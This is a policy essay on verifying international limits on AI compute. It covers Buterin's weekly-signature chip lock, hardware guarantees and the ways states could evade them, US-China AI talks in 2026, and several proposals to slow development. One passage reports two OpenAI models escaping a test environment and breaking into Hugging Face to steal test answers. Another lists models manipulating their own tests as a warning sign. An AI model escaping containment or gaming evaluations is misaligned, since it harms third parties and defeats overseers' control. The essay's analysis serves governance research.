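Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in his essay *d/acc* (January 2025) that armed forces are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and that any safety rule a government passes will by default exempt its own military. His first choice is to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

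Every large AI chip would contain a small trusted component that let it run only if it received signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any of the three declined to sign, the chips would stop at the end of the week. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

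An ordinary licence is for a specific device, so an official can renew it for the air force and refuse it to a university. Buterin's signatures would not be tied to any device. The same short file would authorise every chip in the world to run for the week, so there would be no practical way to authorise one chip without authorising the rest.

The signers could still try to cheat by announcing a pause and quietly passing the file to one ministry. To counter this, Buterin suggests that the chips could also require a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can easily alter. Any signature that worked for the ministry would then be available to everyone else. Buterin treats this requirement as optional, but the design seems to need it.

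The scheme would pause computing rather than cap it. Because it can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a hospital's diagnostic software, it would stop both. This makes it fair between governments and companies, but the signers would hesitate to use it for the same reason.

### How an army could still get an exemption

The first gap is that existing chips have no such lock. If every new chip had one and the world's total computing power doubled every nine months, older chips would make up 10% of the total after about two and a half years and 1% after five. Buterin is willing to leave those shares running, but it matters who owns them, because a government could escape the limit by saving its old chips for the army. One per cent of today's total is 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

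States could also make chips without the lock. China could order them from Huawei, and the Pentagon could order a special batch from an American factory. Petrie and colleagues accept that any state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement this way, though other states would have time to react. The third FlexHEG paper notes that no country yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggests that states might deliberately keep it that way. After several years of export controls, China is unlikely to promise to stay dependent on other countries.

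Key theft from chips is less of a danger here than with location checks, because a chip needs only a public key to check a signature and so holds no secret worth stealing. A thief would gain more from the signers' keys. Someone who stole all three could keep chips running through a pause, although under the blockchain rule this would help the thief's rivals just as much. An attacker who wanted to stop the world's AI would need to disable only one signer.

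A country that refused to join might still receive locked chips if every major factory fitted the locks. It would then depend on three signing bodies in which it had no say, which would give it a strong reason to buy from Huawei or build its own chips. A country that had joined could not unlock its chips by withdrawing, but it could send police to a signing body's office on its territory.

A pause also becomes less effective over time. Buterin admits that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts improvements in algorithms at around 400% a year, or a factor of five. If that rate continued, better algorithms would offset a 90% cut in computing power in about 17 months and a 99% cut in under three years. Having fewer chips for experiments might slow this progress,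 but the pause would not otherwise limit it.

### Who controls the keys and the factory

Whoever chooses the public keys in a chip decides whose signatures it accepts. A factory could add an extra key to one batch, and those chips would accept its holder's signatures as well as those of the treaty's signers. The exemption would be in the hardware, so lawyers reviewing the treaty would not find it. China would have the most reason to worry, because most leading chips are American designs made in Taiwan.

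*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the FlexHEG project, suggests publishing the processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. It also suggests keeping the processor and the enclosure separate, so that different parties could make them. For example, a Chinese enclosure around an American processor might reassure both governments more than either could alone.

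Scanning a sample of chips is a good way to detect widespread tampering, but a government might need only 1,000 altered chips. To have a 95% chance of finding one of them among 5 million, inspectors would have to scan about 15,000. If scanning destroyed the chips, the lost chips would cost around $500 million at the H100's launch price. States could afford that, especially if inspectors could remove the guarantee processor and test it separately.

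The rule for combining signatures matters as much as who holds the keys:

| What chips need | Who can stop them | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly signatures from all three bodies (Buterin) | Any one body | One failure stops every chip |
| A licence from any one of several states (a FlexHEG option) | Only all the states together | One friendly state can keep a violator's chips running |
| Updates signed by all members (a FlexHEG option) | Any member, if chips block themselves without an update | One member can block a repair |

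Three bodies signing every week would produce 156 signatures a year. If each signature had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing to arrive because of a strike, a cyberattack or a court order, the world's AI chips would have about a 14% chance of stopping by accident each year. A grace period would make this much less likely, but it would also delay a deliberate pause.

### Surveillance and sabotage

Critics of built-in controls worry most that they could be misused. A government could use a chip's location reports to watch its owner, and hackers could attack the mechanism that allows a chip to be stopped. CSIS warns that badly designed requirements could erode the trust on which America's chip sales depend. The Chip Security Act addresses these concerns by requiring the commerce secretary to make sure that required mechanisms add no exploitable weakness, although engineers have never found a way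 to guarantee this. It also postpones more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after further study.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge "significant potential for abuse" in any worldwide system for controlling chips. They address the risk of surveillance better than the risk of sabotage. Chips that only issue receipts would let owners see what they were disclosing and refuse an illegal demand. The mechanisms would go into specialised AI chips, not phones. Small clusters could be free to run anything, and some approved work could stay permitted permanently, even if the governments later changed their minds.

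Those last promises would be hard to keep. David Dalrymple, who invented the original FlexHEG idea, wanted rules that limited future rules, so that no update could ever make chips report back to an authority. The 2025 paper he co-wrote concludes that this is probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define a "back door" precisely enough for a computer to recognise one, and then write permanent software without mistakes. Even if they managed it, the governments in charge of the rules might not want to limit their own power to change them.

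A defence ministry's strongest objection would be the risk of sabotage. If a chip needs a foreign signature every three months, a rival could disable it during a war by withholding the signature. Receipts without enforcement avoid that danger, but equipment from an international project would still read everything that entered and left the ministry's chips. Early versions would also need a register of the chips' locations and occasional visits from inspectors. Petrie and colleagues would like governments to require tamper protection and attestation in the chips they buy for their own high-security work, provided this does not "significantly hamper that procurement".

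## US-China talks and slowdown proposals in 2026

Both governments would have to accept a limit on American and Chinese computing power, whether a treaty or a chip enforces it. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Nothing either government has published from those meetings caps computing power or allows data centre inspections. The proposals that go further come from outside government.

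### Companies ask Washington for brakes

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Their main worry was AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

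Two OpenAI models had just alarmed the industry by escaping from a test environment, reaching the open internet and breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone after such a scare, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. The companies want a neutral body to check that everyone slows down together. As described, the rules would cover every company but not a model that a government trains for itself.

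In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wanted action first inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China (Wagman, 2026, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*). The leaders of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slower pace (Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan because he also wanted tighter chip controls on China.

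Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face breach and said the laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Each company can slow down on its own, but Bessent's remark doesn't address their complaint that the first one to do so loses.

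### Two accounts of one agreement

Trump and Xi first agreed to government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement on gov.cn. The first session was held in September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described it beforehand as the first official US-China meeting devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry treated the AI session as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators can bargain over chip exports, but a promise about military data centres would presumably require defence officials to take part.

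Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of what they agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
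| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Limit on compute | None | None |
| Inspection | None | None |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text doesn't use it. Negotiators who wanted to limit "super intelligence" would have to specify whether they meant every AI system, including spam filters, or only the superhuman AI that MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent.

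A separate Chinese account of the presidents' meeting adds that AI "must be kept under human control". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes that line and points out that the September agreement has no enforcement or verification, so it isn't arms control. She would judge it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. Such steps can come long before limits, or without them. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline while failing to agree on inspections for nuclear tests.

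### Telling a rival about an accident

Bessent said the channel's purpose was "moving from opaque to more transparency". According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks and named runaway AI agents and non-state actors. Neither category includes deliberate actions by governments.

Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements also didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

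The Hugging Face case suggests that a prompt warning could be hard to give. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. During those days, Washington could not have warned Beijing about an escape that the responsible company hadn't noticed.

If a military laboratory's secret model escaped, the laboratory might know at once and keep quiet. The army would have the same reason to lie as Soviet officials had after the 1979 anthrax leak, and the September texts give its rival no right to check. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Those could help after an accident, but they wouldn't show either side what the other was training.

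### The November meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

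Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In its only sentence on AI, Xi calls for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

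It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. The two presidents did talk about AI, and either government could count that as the exchange, but neither seems to have published an account of a separate session. In a photo caption on 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. The caption accompanied an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026), who wanted the countries' next discussion to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods also focused on the period before release. An army may never release its models, so talks with this focus could easily miss them.

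Bessent said after the summit that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is much broader than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Because the understanding covers how armed forces use AI, not how they build it, either country could train a military model with 10^27 FLOP and still comply, provided that an officer approved the model's decisions.

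The United States tightened its export rules on the day of the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. A week before the summit, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily (2026) had accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Beijing still calls the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

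Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Advance notice of large training runs

Daley proposes a modest bargain in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above an agreed number of FLOP before it began, and would ban large runs that nobody had declared or monitored. The bargain would not limit the size of declared runs.

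National law in each country would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both governments would compare some of those records with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat could ask for managed access to the site. The two sides would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and on the consequences. Other countries that host many chips would also have to cooperate.

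How much warning a rival gets depends on the notice period and the length of the run:

warning time = notice period + length of training run

The agreement might require 30 days' notice before any run above 10^26 FLOP. Under the assumptions used in the earlier tables, such a run would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so the rival would learn of the model about two months before it was finished. On a million H100s, the run would take three days and the rival would have 33 days' warning. As clusters grow, nearly all the warning has to come from the notice period, and developers will want a shorter one if they have to wait a month to start a three-day run.

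Daley argues that governments that don't expect a small lead to last would gain more from avoiding a surprise, and the emergency effort to catch up that would follow, than from keeping their own plans secret.

The calculation changes if a lead might become permanent. Suppose American leaders think a secret training run has a 30% chance of giving them a lasting advantage, and that announcing it would cut the chance to 20%, because China would rush its own project or try to steal the model. The expected loss from announcing it would be a tenth of the value they place on lasting dominance. If they value dominance as highly as Trump's remark implies, no amount of protection from surprise would make up for that loss. China, which is behind, would welcome the warning. Daley concedes that the leading country would have no incentive to accept monitoring in this case, and he offers no solution.

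### How better monitoring can make secrecy harder

Even two willing governments would face a problem that Daley considers peculiar to AI. Arms-control inspectors have always had to balance assurance against secrecy, but he thinks that in AI, improving one can worsen the other.

If a site sent the secretariat frequent readings of its electricity use, inspectors with simple tools would learn only when the site was busy. Better AI software could later pick out a training run from the same readings. That would help catch cheats, but it might also reveal when military analysts were working through the night. If the army objected and started sending averages instead, inspectors could no longer rule out a hidden run. Politicians who never liked the agreement could then point to the gap and demand on-site inspectors, who would see far more than the readings showed.

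This adds to Coe and Vaynman's account, in which a state can tolerate access up to a certain point. If Daley is right, that point changes as software makes the same records more revealing. Inspectors can also keep old records, so a government that hands over a harmless-looking log in 2026 has to guess what inspectors could learn from it with the software of 2030.

The argument is convincing for logs and power meters, but less so for equipment that reports only whether a site stayed under a limit, because software can extract little from a yes or no. Daley mentions hardware that could confirm how chips were used without disclosing training details. Nobody has yet built a version that two rival militaries would trust, so for now negotiators would rely on the kind of records he worries about.

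### Pressure in return for a slowdown

Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to win a deal that slows both countries. The obvious way to throttle China would be to restrict its access to chips.

Unlike Daley, they address the case of a follower that would rather race than stay behind. They propose making racing less attractive, then offering relief in return for a mutual limit. The 2025 deal over rare earths suggests that this can work, but China could respond to new pressure by cutting off minerals again or buying more from Huawei. China would also have to believe that the relief would last, and Washington's changes of policy on chip exports give it little reason to.

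Pressure on China also does not make the United States comply with an agreement. Once both countries had slowed down, China would need a way to check American laboratories, including military ones, and threatening its chip supply does not provide one.

### A limit on new gigawatts

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, which the venture capitalist Albert Wenger published on his blog Continuations in August 2026, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Data centres are relatively easy to see. Wenger argues that AI that improves itself will need huge amounts of extra capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it considerably.

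He models his proposed checks on nuclear safeguards. Governments would declare data centres of a gigawatt or more, which satellites can see. Inspectors would account for processors and memory as the IAEA accounts for uranium, and would visit sites both routinely and at short notice. He also thinks the AI companies would gain from a slowdown, because their customers are years away from making full use of current models and the race forces everyone to overspend. He accepts that a slowdown would probably cause a stock market fall, but would rather the market fell now than after a larger credit bubble had formed.

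How the two countries divided the new gigawatts would determine how far China stayed behind. For example, the United States might start with 70 units of compute and China with 10, roughly their shares of what the world has added recently. If both may grow by 30%, they end at 91 and 13, still a ratio of seven to one. If each may add 20 units, they end at 90 and 30, or three to one. Beijing would presumably hold out for something like the second formula, and many people in Washington would object that it favors China.

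A cap on construction also would not restrict existing chips. At 1,000 watts per chip, ignoring cooling, a one-gigawatt site could power a million H100s, enough to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about 27 days. The owner could later get more computing from the same power supply by installing more efficient chips. Wenger wants delay rather than a ceiling on any particular model, so these gaps don't defeat his plan, but they would let a signatory keep training ever larger models for some years.

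His nuclear comparison is weaker than he suggests. He cites the inspection regime that the United States and the Soviet Union built, which he says has held for over fifty years, but those two powers exempted their own military material from it. A data-centre treaty between the United States and China would require today's equivalent powers to accept inspection first.

### Warning signs agreed in advance

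Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks governments should agree on a list of warning signs. Specified kinds of AI development would slow or pause when those signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. She thinks it is a mistake to negotiate the speed of development itself.

Her examples include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models that try to manipulate their own tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in computing. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but thinks it would be enough to make cheating so easy to detect, and its consequences so severe, that complying became the rational choice.

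This avoids the argument about whether today's models are dangerous, because a government that thinks they aren't can sign and expect never to have to slow down. But the signs would be hard for a rival state to check. Most appear first inside a laboratory, and Wagman notes that placing independent evaluators in companies doesn't solve the problem between rival states. A rise in computing is the easiest sign to see from outside, but it is hard to interpret. The capacity that the industry adds each quarter already grows about two and a half times a year, so negotiators would have to define an "unusual" rise against a baseline that keeps changing. The leading country would also be the most likely to cross the threshold, which gives it a reason to want a high one.

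### What the proposals ask of armies

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Military computing |
|---|---|---|
| Daley | Large runs that nobody declared | Covered only if the agreement and national laws include military chips and operators |
| Goldstein and Salib | The pace of development in both countries | Depends on the terms that the two sides reach |
| Wenger | New data-centre gigawatts | Not mentioned |
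| Wagman | Specified development steps after agreed warnings | Military use is among the subjects on which she expects no early agreement |

Daley's proposal could most easily include armies, because it would cover any operator of a large cluster. But it relies on national law to bind them, so legislators would have to write laws that include armies, whereas their reporting laws exclude them.

Wagman has good reason to avoid military use, because a pact would never get started if negotiators first had to settle the ethics of autonomous weapons. Still, a pact could cover loss of control in both military and commercial laboratories without setting rules for how armies fight.

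Suppose a defence ministry already owns a 100-megawatt site with 100,000 H100s and plans a run of 10^26 FLOP there. Wenger's limit would not affect the run, because the site already exists and is a tenth of the size at which he would require a declaration. Under Wagman's pact, the run might count as a warning sign if anyone outside the ministry knew about it. Daley's agreement would require notice of the run if the ministry's chips were covered, and his secretariat could ask to visit if it suspected a hidden run. MIRI's draft treaty would ban the run.

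### A joint research programme

Five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and eleven colleagues. They draw on past cooperation to examine how far the two countries could verify each other's promises about AI.

In a precedent from outside AI, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories exchanged technical knowledge in the 1990s on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The scientists found useful work to do together, but the exchanges collapsed at the end of the decade, when Americans accused China of stealing weapons secrets.

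Shih and colleagues describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as approaches that could complement each other. The names roughly fit the methods in earlier sections. For a claim such as "this site trained no model above 10^24 FLOP last month", oversight could mean auditors reading records and interviewing staff. Proof could mean signed receipts from chips or repeated computation. Infrastructure could mean recorders and meters installed at the data centre. If a forged record fooled the auditors, a mismatch with the receipts might still expose it.

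They also want research on verification tools that both countries can trust. Even a good tool from one country is useless if the other suspects a back door, as Beijing did with Nvidia's H20. Engineers from both countries could work together to design a recorder and try to break it before either government accepts any limit. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

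The US and China could take up such work in their official dialogue with little political risk, since neither would have to slow its AI development. The first tests would probably take place in commercial data centres, where a flaw in the equipment would leak business secrets. A defence ministry would want much more testing before allowing the same equipment into its own buildings.
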